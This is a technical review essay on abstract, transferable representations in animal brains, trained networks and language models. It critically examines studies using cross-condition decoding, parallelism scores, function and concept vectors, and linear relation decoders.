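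| Patterns taken from problem 1 | Calculation | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest time course | D V₁ | 80% | 80% |
| Strongest group of neurons | U₁ᵀ D | 80% | 20% |
| All matched pairs | diagonal of U₁ᵀ D V₁ | 100% | 0% |

In the mice, time courses from one problem explained activity in another problem as well as they explained the remaining activity in their own. This was true in both prefrontal cortex and hippocampal area CA1. The time courses also transferred between brain areas, and so between animals, which shows only that the same events occur in every problem. Groups of neurons explained less activity in a different problem than in their own, and so did groups paired with their time courses. Both losses were larger in CA1. The prefrontal code was therefore more general than the hippocampal one, but it still differed between layouts.

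Shared patterns of this kind are weaker evidence than a decoder that transfers. In the inverted code, the bicycle's context axis explains all the variation that context causes for the car, yet a decoder trained on the bicycle gets every car trial wrong. The matched-pair test would also miss this reversal, because it squares the diagonal entries. Chericoni and colleagues make the related point that a linear map can turn one set of patterns into another without preserving the axis that a decoder uses.

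One of Samborska and colleagues' analyses does keep the sign. They used recent choices and rewards to estimate how strongly the mouse favoured each port, which is close to what a monkey has to remember in Harlow's task. They measured how each neuron's activity depended on this preference and correlated the results across problems. The correlations were higher in the prefrontal cortex than in CA1, where they were not significantly above zero on trials when the mouse chose B, the port that moved. But by the time of the recordings, the mice had stopped improving from one problem to the next, so the data do not show whether the shared code helps a mouse learn a new layout.

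### Reusing a code to learn faster

Goudar, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2023) tested this by intervening in recurrent networks in *Schema formation in a neural population subspace underlies learning-to-learn*. Each problem paired two new stimuli with two fixed responses. Unlike Wang and colleagues' agents, these networks learned by correcting errors in their outputs, and their weights kept changing from problem to problem. A network took a few thousand trials to learn its first problem, a few hundred to learn its second, and about 20 to learn a new one after several hundred problems.

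For each response, the researchers split the activity into a part shared across the first 50 problems and a part that depended on the stimuli. The shared part, which they call the decision subspace, had about 2.4 dimensions but explained 88.5% of the variance. The stimulus part had about eight dimensions and hardly affected the outputs.

After a network had learned one problem, the researchers changed its output weights so that they no longer read from the decision subspace, then froze them. The network could still learn a second problem, but only by building a new code for the responses, and it learned as slowly as an untrained network. Experience still sped up learning when the researchers froze the output weights without changing them, and when they changed only how the weights read from the stimulus subspace. Reusing the decision code therefore caused the faster learning.

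The networks reused knowledge of when to wait and how to produce either response. This knowledge is part of the task's structure, but a fixed output layer also pushes the network to represent the same response in the same way in every problem. The reused representation also depended partly on the stimuli. New stimuli tended to distort it, and most of the weight changes during learning counteracted the distortion. As these changes accumulated, new stimuli distorted the representation less, which made learning faster still.

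In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same arrangement in the premotor cortex of three macaques. In each session, the monkeys learned which of two buttons to press for each of two new images, then did the same with one or two further pairs. A decoder trained to read the decision from the first pair also worked on the later pairs, without a significant loss of accuracy. A decoder for the images failed even when the first pair returned.

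The failure may be weak evidence about how the brain encodes images. Each pair had one image per button and appeared in its own block of trials, so two images that shared a button always came from different blocks. If the activity drifted slowly over the session, a decoder could have identified the image from the drift and the decision alone. It would then fail when the same image returned in a later block.

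The decision code could also be a plan to move the hand up or down. To check this, Tian and colleagues had two of the monkeys learn the first pair with the buttons reversed. The movements were the same, but the activity no longer followed the earlier pattern, which suggests that the code involves more than movement. However, the reversal always came last, and the monkeys did not always master it, so conflict between the old and new rules could also have changed the activity. Problems in which the monkeys reused more of the decision code took fewer trials to learn (R² of 0.47 and 0.49 in the two monkeys). The reversal, which had low reuse and slow learning, contributed to this correlation, and unlike Goudar and colleagues, the researchers did not manipulate the code.

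### New items in a hidden order

Harlow's task has only two roles, winner and loser. In transitive inference, each item has a place in an order, and the learner must infer that A > C from A > B and B > C. In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay used reinforcement learning to train networks that could adjust some of their own connections during an episode. Every episode had new random items, usually eight in the analyses. For the first 20 trials, the network saw only neighbouring pairs and was told after each choice whether it was right. The next ten trials could use any pair.

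Although the networks had trained only on neighbouring pairs, they did better on distant ones, as monkeys and people do. To see why, the researchers showed one network single items after it had learned an order. The activity each item produced lined up with the network's output weights according to the item's rank, from strongly positive for A to strongly negative for H. The network represented rank along this same direction in every episode, even though the items were new each time.

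The network's input weights for the two positions on the screen were nearly opposite, so showing X and Y together produced approximately the activity for X minus the activity for Y. If ψ(X) is the learned activity for X alone and w is the vector of output weights, the network's choice depends on

w · (ψ(X) − ψ(Y)) ∝ rank of X − rank of Y

where a higher rank means a place nearer to A. A larger difference in rank is easier to tell from noise, which explains the advantage for distant pairs.

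The researchers could not reliably decode either item's rank from the activity for a pair, because the subtraction leaves mainly the difference. They found the code for rank when they presented items one at a time. Someone who recorded only during ordinary trials might have concluded that the network had no such code.

Most of the 30 training runs produced this kind of network, which could also join lists. After learning A to D and E to H as separate lists, it needed only a few trials with D and E to order all eight items. When shown D and E, the network reactivated patterns for their neighbours C and F, so it could update items that were not on the screen. These reactivated patterns were almost uncorrelated with those the items themselves produced, and a search for the original patterns missed them. Two runs produced networks that learned only from the items on the screen, and these managed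 passable transitive inference but could not join lists.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to find rewards in grids and branching mazes where random vectors stood for the locations, with new vectors in every test environment. In more than 60% of test runs in the grids, it took shortcuts that it had not seen, compared with 2% for random behaviour. Its internal representations of locations were aligned across environments that had the same layout but different vectors.

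### Does the agent keep only what it needs?

An agent that has learned the structure might reduce its history to a belief about which task it faces. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested this with two levers, only one of which gave a reward. They compared an ordinary recurrent agent with a second agent whose memory they erased after each pull. After the first pull, they told the second agent which lever gave the reward. Both agents scored about 9.5 out of 10. Alver and Precup conclude that the ordinary agent's activity serves as a belief about the task, but equal scores do not show what form that belief takes.

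In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) compared agents' activity with the ideal belief, which they could calculate for their tasks. They trained one network to predict the belief from the activity, as an ordinary decoder does, and another to predict the activity from the belief. The second prediction is harder if the agent keeps details that no longer matter, such as the order of past wins and losses when only their number counts. The researchers also checked that the states predicted by these networks led to equally good choices.

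On a task with two levers that gave rewards with unknown probabilities, agents trained only on reward chose almost optimally, but networks that translated between the agents' activity and the ideal belief did not work well in both directions. The match was closer for agents with an extra component that learned to predict the next observation and reward. On a harder task, where the agent had to give up some immediate reward to find out which lever was best, only the agents with this component learned the best strategy. Because the translating networks had several layers, even a close match does not mean that a linear decoder could read the belief from the agents' activity.

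## Hidden context in language models

Language models can also adapt to a new task without changing their weights, because the examples in the prompt serve as their memory. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) used a language model to turn written instructions into inputs for smaller networks, which then performed unfamiliar tasks with an average accuracy of 83%. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) instead gave language models a task with a hidden context that no instruction mentioned, and measured cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) inside the models.

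### The reversal task as text

The task closely follows the one given to neurosurgical patients in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*. Four pseudowords, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru", replace the images. In each context, two of the words require "left" and two require "right", and a correct response earns $25 or $5. The context switches without warning every 15 to 32 trials, and all four correct responses reverse when it does. Each session uses new pseudowords, so a model cannot know the answers from its earlier training.

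The prompt has one line per finished trial, with the word, the response and the amount. The last line contains only the current word. Zeng and Wang compare the model's scores for "left" and "right" as the next word and take the higher-scoring word as its choice.

The main text and the Methods differ on what the model reads next. In the main text, the finished line contains the model's own response and the reward it earned, so a wrong answer appears with $0. In the Methods, the line always contains the correct response and its reward, and the $0 goes only into a separate log. The Methods are probably right, since they describe the prompt step by step and distinguish the line from the log.

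If so, the models never receive negative feedback. After a switch, they read a correct line that contradicts earlier lines about the same word. The human volunteers saw $0 after an error and had to work out that the other response was right, so the models had a slightly easier task. One advantage is that the prompt does not depend on the model's choices, so many errors in a session do not fill it with wrong answers, which might have affected the activity.

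### Sorting the sessions

Zeng and Wang recorded internal activity from 11 open-weight models, four from the Llama family and seven from Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model completed 30 sessions. The models all date from 2024, so we can infer little about current models from their success rates.

A session counted only if the model was right significantly more often than chance on the last trial before each switch. Zeng and Wang then looked at the first trial after each switch that used a different word from the one that had revealed the switch. If accuracy on these trials was significantly above 50%, they labelled the session "inference present"; otherwise, they labelled it "inference absent".

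This criterion is strict. A session has 9 to 15 switches, so the model has to get at least 8 out of 9 right, or 12 out of 15. A session with 11 out of 15 correct counts as "absent", although the model may well have inferred most of the switches. Only 16.2% of the sessions qualified as "present", and larger models qualified more often.

People qualified far more often, but Zeng and Wang kept only those who got at least 80% of all trials right. Someone who relearned each word separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23.5 trials, and so score about 83% at best. A few more mistakes would have excluded that person, so the filter favoured people who inferred the context.

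### Transfer across pseudowords

The researchers sampled activity twice in each trial, once just before the new word appeared and once after the word but before the response. They left out the first and last layers, joined the activity of the others into one vector, and kept only trials that the model got right. To test transfer across words, they trained a decoder to tell the contexts apart using trials with two of the words, then tested it on trials with the other two. The table gives the results for activity sampled after the word appeared.

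| Context code | Inference present | Inference absent |
|---|---|---|
| All layers: ordinary decoding | 0.862 | 0.788 |
| All layers: CCGP | 0.850 | 0.754 |
| All layers: PS | 0.495 | 0.407 |
| Top third of layers: ordinary decoding | 0.922 | 0.843 |
| Top third of layers: CCGP | 0.916 | 0.814 |
| Top third of layers: PS | 0.534 | 0.451 |

Decoders that distinguished two words were about 99% accurate in both groups, even when trained in one context and tested in the other. This is unsurprising because the word is the model's most recent input.

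The transfer of the context code is more informative because the response alone cannot explain it. In two of the six possible training pairs, the two words share a response. "Left" might then always occur in context 1 during training, but it would always occur in context 2 for the other two words, so a decoder that relied on the response would get every test trial wrong. Even if the other four pairs transferred perfectly, these two would have to average at least 55% to produce the overall CCGP of 0.850.

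It is less clear that inference depends on the form of the code, because ordinary decoding of context was also 7.4 percentage points more accurate in sessions with inference. This accounts for most of the 9.6-point difference in CCGP.

The comparison also pools models of very different sizes. More of the sessions with inference came from larger models, and context was also easier to decode in those models. The significance test shuffled sessions across all 11 models, so it does not separate the effect of inference from the effect of size. Comparing sessions from the same model would separate the two.

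Zeng and Wang compared correct and error trials within the sessions that showed inference, and found that the context code was less abstract on error trials, especially as measured by PS. However, errors are most likely just after a switch, when the prompt contains little evidence of the new context, so the code should be weaker then anyway.

They also repeated Bernardi and colleagues' analysis with eight conditions. In most splits of this analysis, the decoder is trained on each test word in the opposite context. CCGP for context was much lower here, 0.666 with inference and 0.576 without, probably because the models encode the words so strongly.

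### Differences between layers

In the test across words, the context code strengthened from the lower to the higher layers, while the word code was already near its maximum in the lower layers. Zeng and Wang compare the higher layers to the hippocampus, although abstraction commonly increases with depth. Yang and colleagues observed this increase in trained image networks and from visual area V4 to the later area IT in the macaque brain, as they had predicted from their theory.

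In the analysis with eight conditions, ordinary decoding of context from the lowest third of layers was 0.449 with inference and 0.346 without. It should not fall so far below 0.5, because every test condition also appears in training. One possible cause is that the researchers kept the trials in order of condition when they divided them into five groups for testing. Each test group would then come mostly from conditions that were nearly absent from training. This would make "ordinary" decoding partly a transfer test, and comparing it with CCGP would be less informative.

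### Context before the word appears

Just before the new word appeared, CCGP for context was 0.911 in sessions with inference and 0.884 in sessions without. A transferable code for context does not seem to be enough for inference, since the models that failed had one too.

But this score does not really test transfer. Zeng and Wang labelled each trial by its upcoming word, response and reward, none of which the model had seen yet, and a decoder for the upcoming word was at chance. The activity therefore held no information about the word left out of training, and CCGP was almost the same as ordinary decoding (0.921 and 0.895). Bernardi and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling the period before the image with the conditions of the previous trial. The equivalent test here would train a decoder on trials that follow "baf" or "teq" and test it on trials that follow "zir" or "dru".

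Without that test, the decoder may be using only the last line of the prompt. If the prompt always shows the correct response, the last word and response together determine the context, except at a switch. The decoder could then succeed using only a conjunctive code for the eight combinations of word and response.

A model could even infer the new rule without representing the context. If "baf right" appears after a switch and the next word is "zir", the model could find earlier places where "baf right" occurred and copy the response that accompanied "zir" nearby. This would work like the look-up table that might explain the monkeys' behaviour. Zeng and Wang found that attention, the mechanism by which these models draw on earlier text, shifted more around switches in sessions with inference, which is compatible with both a representation of context and copying.

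Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, measured how much recent text alone can raise a decoder's score. They prompted six language models with sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit letters along the way. An ideal observer keeps a belief, which is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states, and updates it after each letter x:

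η_new = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. Linear probes predicted this belief from the models' activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and the model.

For comparison, Balcells and colleagues fed the models letters drawn independently, or letters that depended only on the previous one. They then computed the belief that the full process would imply from the last few letters. When they used only the last letter, the probes were nearly perfect on all the sequences, because a few distinct letters are easy to separate in so many dimensions. When they used up to 20 letters, the probes usually scored higher on activity from the full process, but still scored surprisingly high on the simpler sequences in three of the four families of processes. A probe's score is therefore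 evidence that a model tracks the hidden state only to the extent that it exceeds the score on such controls. Zeng and Wang's chance baselines shuffle labels or scramble activity, so they do not measure how well probes score on these simpler sequences.

After the word appeared, CCGP across words in the top layers was 0.814 even without inference, which is better evidence that a transferable code is not enough for inference. But this figure uses correct trials from whole blocks, while the test of inference uses a single trial soon after each switch. A model might form the context code after reading several lines but not after one. Measuring CCGP on that one trial would show whether the model fails to form the code in time or fails to use it.

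In a different task, models did leave unused some information that could be read from their activity. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, sorted sentences into two classes by their position along a direction in a model's activity, then gave the model labelled examples in the prompt. The model was more accurate when the two classes formed compact, well-separated groups in the final layer (accuracy and the groups' dimensionality had a correlation of −0.87). But simple learning algorithms applied to the same activity could classify the sentences more accurately than the model did.

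### Training on the task

Zeng and Wang also modified the models to test whether geometry and inference change together. In the first experiment, they froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional weights to predict responses and rewards in new sessions. They excluded the first trial after each switch from the training objective and used different pseudowords for training and evaluation.

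The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first trial that required inference rose from 45% to 77%. In the analysis with eight conditions, CCGP for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and PS rose from 0.481 to 0.638. Learning to predict the task made the context code more abstract without any instruction about geometry, as also happened in the networks that Johnston and Fusi trained on many tasks. The more abstract code might have improved inference, or the same training might have produced both changes.

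### Training the geometry directly

The second experiment reversed the approach. Zeng and Wang trained the models to have parallel directions and did not score their predictions at all. For each of the three variables v (context, response and reward), four arrows d connect conditions that differ in that variable while the other two stay the same. The loss penalises angles between these arrows:

L = Σᵥ mean of [1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)] over all pairs of arrows for v

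The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first trial that required inference rose to 63%. Training only the lower layers raised this accuracy by about 5 points, which was not significant. Training only the middle layers raised it by 17 points, and training only the higher layers by 21. Zeng and Wang conclude that abstract geometry plays a functional role in inference.

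However, besides encouraging parallel arrows, the loss uses the true context, response and reward for every trial. The researchers took the activity from the current word, before the model responded, so the arrows from "left" to "right" can line up consistently only if that activity already contains the correct answer. The training therefore teaches the model something about the answer, which could improve its responses without making it rely on a context code.

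The loss also aligns different arrows from those in the test across words. In that test, each arrow joins the same word in both contexts, but the loss uses arrows that join words requiring the same response. Suppose "baf" requires "left" in context 1 and "zir" requires "left" in context 2. The arrow for "left" then goes from "baf" in context 1 to "zir" in context 2, and the arrow for "right" may go from "zir" in context 1 to "baf" in context 2. If the activity is the sum of a word component and a context component, these two arrows include opposite steps between the words. The loss falls as those steps shrink, so it favours a code for context and response at the expense of the words.

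Training the higher layers brought their PS to about 0.87. This mainly confirms that the training worked, since the loss aligns one of the pairings that PS searches. Accuracy at the end of the recovery period after a switch also rose, from 71% to 82%, so the benefit was not limited to the first inference. Training without the response term and training with shuffled context labels would be useful controls.

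A more specific test would leave the weights alone and shift the activity for one word along a context direction estimated from the other words, an intervention that the monkey studies lacked. Balcells and colleagues did something similar with beliefs. When they shifted the activity towards a different belief, the model's predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, but shifts to random beliefs did not do this. The shift also changed the part of the belief that determines the next letter's probabilities, which may explain the effect on predictions. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that patching a subspace for concepts largely restored performance after the prompt had been corrupted.

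Comparing such interventions across models of different sizes requires a common scale. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, added concept directions to the activity of models of increasing size. With a fixed raw coefficient, the effect seemed to grow with model size. But the same coefficient changed the activity by 12% to 27% of its overall size, depending on the model. The trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected any one of three choices: the units, the measure of the effect, or the layer and strength of the intervention.

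### Other uses of the measures

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published replication or critique of Zeng and Wang's experiments. A few other studies have applied similar measures to language models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used PS to check whether the direction from one concept to another stays the same across contexts. The score had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the model's accuracy at inferring concepts, but the study did not intervene on the parallel directions to test whether the model uses them.

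*Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applied a form of cross-condition decoding to language-model embeddings of people's narratives. Decoders trained on versions of Cinderella also explained some of the variation in accounts of a routine, apparently because the embeddings contain shared information about time. This result does not show how a model solves a task with a hidden rule.

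*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides clearer evidence that training can create a factorised code, using a purpose-built task. Each token combined symbols from five independent sources, although nothing in the data indicated this. After training, the network represented each source in its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly at right angles to the others. The untrained network had no such structure. A joint code for the five sources would have needed 243 dimensions.

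CCGP and PS can also miss structure that a model shares between tasks. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that language models represent numbers in separate subspaces for different tasks, but linear maps can largely convert one subspace into another. A decoder trained on one task may therefore fail on another, even though the relations among the numbers are similar in both.

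## Relational concepts across prompt formats and stored facts

Zeng and Wang's models had to infer a hidden context. A language model must likewise infer a relation when its prompt gives only examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", which it should continue with "dirty". The words are the entities, and the relation between them is the structure. Because the same relation can appear in English, in French or in a multiple-choice question, researchers can change the format as well as the words and test whether the model still represents the relation in the same way.

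### Function vectors

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keep a vector for each one. Every layer contains attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's vector. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about which task a prompt demonstrates.

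They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer showed the relation, and replaced one head's output with that head's average. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

score = P(right answer with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer without the change)

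This is activation patching with an average instead of a single recording. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's score over tasks and took the heads with the highest averages (ten in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). For each task, they added up these heads' average outputs and called the sum the task's function vector.

Adding this vector to a model's activity can make it perform the task without any examples. On six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, GPT-J's accuracy with only a query word rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the larger Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model got right when it had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt "The word 'x', means", the antonym vector raised GPT-J's rate of correct antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. These results suggested that a function vector encodes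 the relation itself, although the model had to answer with a word in every setting.

### Two ways to choose attention heads

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the format more radically. They used seven concepts (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural), each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters.

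Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads once by patching score, averaged over all three formats, and once by representational similarity analysis (RSA). For RSA, they calculated the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then correlated these similarities with a matrix that had 1 for pairs with the same concept and 0 for all other pairs. The sum of the top heads by patching score is again a function vector, and they call the sum of the top heads by RSA a concept vector.

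A head can get a fairly high RSA score without ignoring the format, because about a third of the pairs that share a concept also share a format. A head with a separate, unrelated pattern for each of the 21 combinations of concept and format would score 0.54, while one that responded only to the concept would score 1. The full similarity matrices are more informative. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors grouped the prompts mainly by concept, and function vectors grouped them by format. Function vectors for the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 regardless of concept, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers chose the concept-vector heads for grouping prompts by concept.

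The two rankings had few heads in common. The table gives the number that appeared near the top of both.

| Heads taken from each ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 or top 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Top 50 | 12 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Top 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the 100 heads with the largest causal effect and the 100 that most strongly group prompts by concept have 28 heads in common. Two random sets of 100 would share about ten, because the model has 1,024 heads. Heads with a large causal effect are thus more likely than others to group prompts by concept, though the best heads on the two measures are different.

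Different heads do not necessarily mean different mechanisms, because the heads selected can depend on the method used to find them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds the heads that make up function vectors by measuring how far each head's output departs from its predicted average. For one task, only two of the ten heads it selected were among the ten that patching selected.

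Patching within one format might favour heads that are specific to that format. To check this, Opiełka and colleagues took average outputs from one format and inserted them into scrambled prompts in another. In each of the six combinations of formats, the top five heads included one to four of the original function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads.

### Right angles and shared components

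For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts, even when the multiple-choice answer was a word rather than a letter. Opiełka and colleagues infer that the vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and that any general code for "antonym" is not linearly accessible across formats.

The second part of this inference does not follow. Suppose that each concept and each format has its own axis, and that the format has three times as much influence on the activity:

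antonym, open-ended = (1, 0, 3, 0)

synonym, open-ended = (0, 1, 3, 0)

antonym, multiple-choice = (1, 0, 0, 3)

synonym, multiple-choice = (0, 1, 0, 3)

The two open-ended vectors have a cosine of 0.9, which matches the average for real function vectors, while the two antonym vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. But the code is perfectly factorised, because the arrow from antonym to synonym is (−1, 1, 0, 0) in both formats. The parallelism score (PS) is therefore 1, and a decoder trained on open-ended prompts would classify every multiple-choice prompt correctly. The format hides the shared code, just as the stretched vehicle axis hid the code for context.

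Patching average outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, which suggests that the formats share something. A small shared component could explain this, as could later layers that respond in the same way to two unrelated directions. A researcher could test between these explanations by subtracting each format's average vector before comparing concepts, or by training a decoder on one format and testing it on the other.

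### Steering the answer for "salty"

To compare the effects of the two kinds of vector, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of two concepts. One prompt contained antonyms and translations into French, and ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the first part of the French translation, "salé", and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows the token whose probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

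| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the punctuation of a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector led to "sweet" every time. In another experiment, the ambiguous prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely. It seems that these vectors strengthen the antonym relation and the prompt determines the language.

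The pattern was less consistent for other concepts and models. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects, and the researchers had chosen the number of heads and the strength of the intervention using antonym prompts. They also steered the model with vectors from different formats and compared its whole set of predictions, which agreed more closely for concept vectors. But this comparison favours weak vectors, because two interventions that barely change the predictions will always agree.

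Concept vectors also had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples. The earlier paper *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) reported 58% accuracy for function vectors and 2% for concept vectors in this setting with Llama 3.1 70B. It also reported that a concept vector could encode the right concept when the model answered incorrectly.

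Researchers have to test transfer and causal importance separately because the two tests pick out different heads. The heads whose code stays the same across formats cannot start the task by themselves, while the output of the heads with causal effects changes greatly with the format.

It is still unclear whether the model uses the concept-vector heads in ordinary prompts. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the concept while the function-vector heads carry out the task, or that they may be a backup. Patching tests whether one head alone can restore the answer, so it could miss heads that work only in combination. Removing the concept-vector heads while the model reads intact examples would better test whether the model needs them.

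A model may also represent the same task in several ways. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended function vectors from examples to other prompts that specify a task. Opiełka and colleagues cite it as evidence that different ways of prompting produce different causal representations.

### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". In one version of the task, the model had to continue a familiar list, for example from Monday to Tuesday. In two others, it had to find the letter or word just before or after a star in a jumbled sequence. The best attention head had an RSA score of 0.16 for these concepts, compared with 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation.

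The arithmetic used for the 21 combinations gives a score of 0.44 for a head with an unrelated pattern for each combination of concept and version. It gives about 0.11 for a head that groups prompts by version and separates "previous" from "next" only slightly within each version. The observed score of 0.16 is close to the second value.

Llama 3.1 70B was nevertheless right 98% of the time on the lists and 62% of the time on the jumbled sequences. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that it relied on other strategies, which they link to poor generalisation. In puzzles where the model had to apply "next" to an alphabet given in the prompt, accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to 10% when two letters were out of place and to 0% when ten or more were. Each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so 35% is seven correct answers.

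The tasks also differ in how the model can solve them. It has to recall what follows Monday, but it can copy the letter after a star from the prompt. It could use separate mechanisms for recalling and copying and still have a general code for "next" within each. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only for linear codes, and they cite Lampinen and colleagues' finding that simple features can dominate a network's activity.

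### Applying a relation decoder to other relations

Models also use relations when they recall facts from training, such as that Paris is the capital of France. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple formula could often approximate this step:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the model's internal vector for the subject, "France", and o is the vector from which it predicts the object, "Paris". Each relation has its own matrix W and constant b. If a decoder fitted on some countries also works on others, it seems natural to conclude that W and b encode the relation "capital of".

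Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying each decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They used 79 relations, mainly with GPT-J, and measured how often the decoder produced the right first token. Decoders for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics all scored around 0.65 on one another's subjects. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristics decoder itself. Decoders for relations whose answer is a country also worked on one another's subjects, while decoders with no property in common scored zero.

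Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders mostly extract broad properties. Suppose the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" and "croissant" both contain a component for France. One decoder could then produce the correct answer to both "In which country is this landmark?" and "Which country is this food from?", although standing in a country and originating there are different relations. The decoder would also work on new landmarks, so success on held-out entities would show only that the model encodes the associated country in the same way for many entities.

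Some of the transfer has even simpler causes. The gender relations have only two possible answers, "man" and "woman", so a decoder that always gave the more common one would be right at least half the time. The decoder for a word's first letter did well on superlatives, probably because many of them begin with the same token as the adjective. Another group of decoders only had to copy a name already in the subject, as with theorems named after mathematicians. The groups did not always match what the researchers expected. Relations about age did not form a group, and those about gender split into one group for people's names and another for roles.

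Two results are harder to explain as properties of entities. The decoder for antonyms of adjectives also worked on nouns, and vice versa, though an antonym decoder has to turn each word into a different answer. Christ and colleagues also trained a compact model to generate decoders for relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3". The generated decoders averaged 96% accuracy on additions and subtractions left out of the model's training. For ordinary relations, this approach worked only if the training set included a relation whose decoder was practically interchangeable with that of the omitted relation.

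### What the subject contributes

The decoders' success varies widely. In OLMo 3 7B, the decoder for capital cities agreed with the model's own answer 87.5% of the time, while the one for people's fathers agreed 7.5% of the time. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) predicted much of this variation without using the relations. They estimated what the model was ready to output about each subject after the neutral words "is known for", then checked how highly this estimate ranked the answer the model gave when asked about a particular relation. Across 28 relations, the resulting score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the decoders' success. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

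Decoders thus tend to work when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports this view with a theory in which the subject's vector contains a linearly decodable component for each relation's answer, and the relation only selects one of these components.

The selection does have a detectable effect on the decoders. Rohweder and colleagues split each decoder's output into a constant and a term that depends on the subject. They then combined the constant from one relation with the subject term from another, using 24 athletes and 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The table shows how often the result was the right answer for the relation that supplied the constant.

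| Relation | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position played | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport played | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The decoder's output resembles a factorised code, because the constant largely determines which relation the output expresses and the subject terms are nearly interchangeable. This is better evidence for a separate relational component than a high overall score for the decoder. But the model gave all 22 capitals correctly and the decoder reproduced only 12, so the decoder misses a good part of what the model does.

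Another weakness of these studies is that they score only the first token. When the model named the university a person attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A decoder can match that token without any information about the person.

### Relation types before and after training

*Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025) studied BERT, an older language model from Google, using 3,600 pairs of concepts of three types: categories (a dog is an animal), parts (a wheel is part of a car) and functions (a stove is used for cooking). For each pair, Gawin took the vector of a marker at the start of the input, which is often used as a summary of the whole text.

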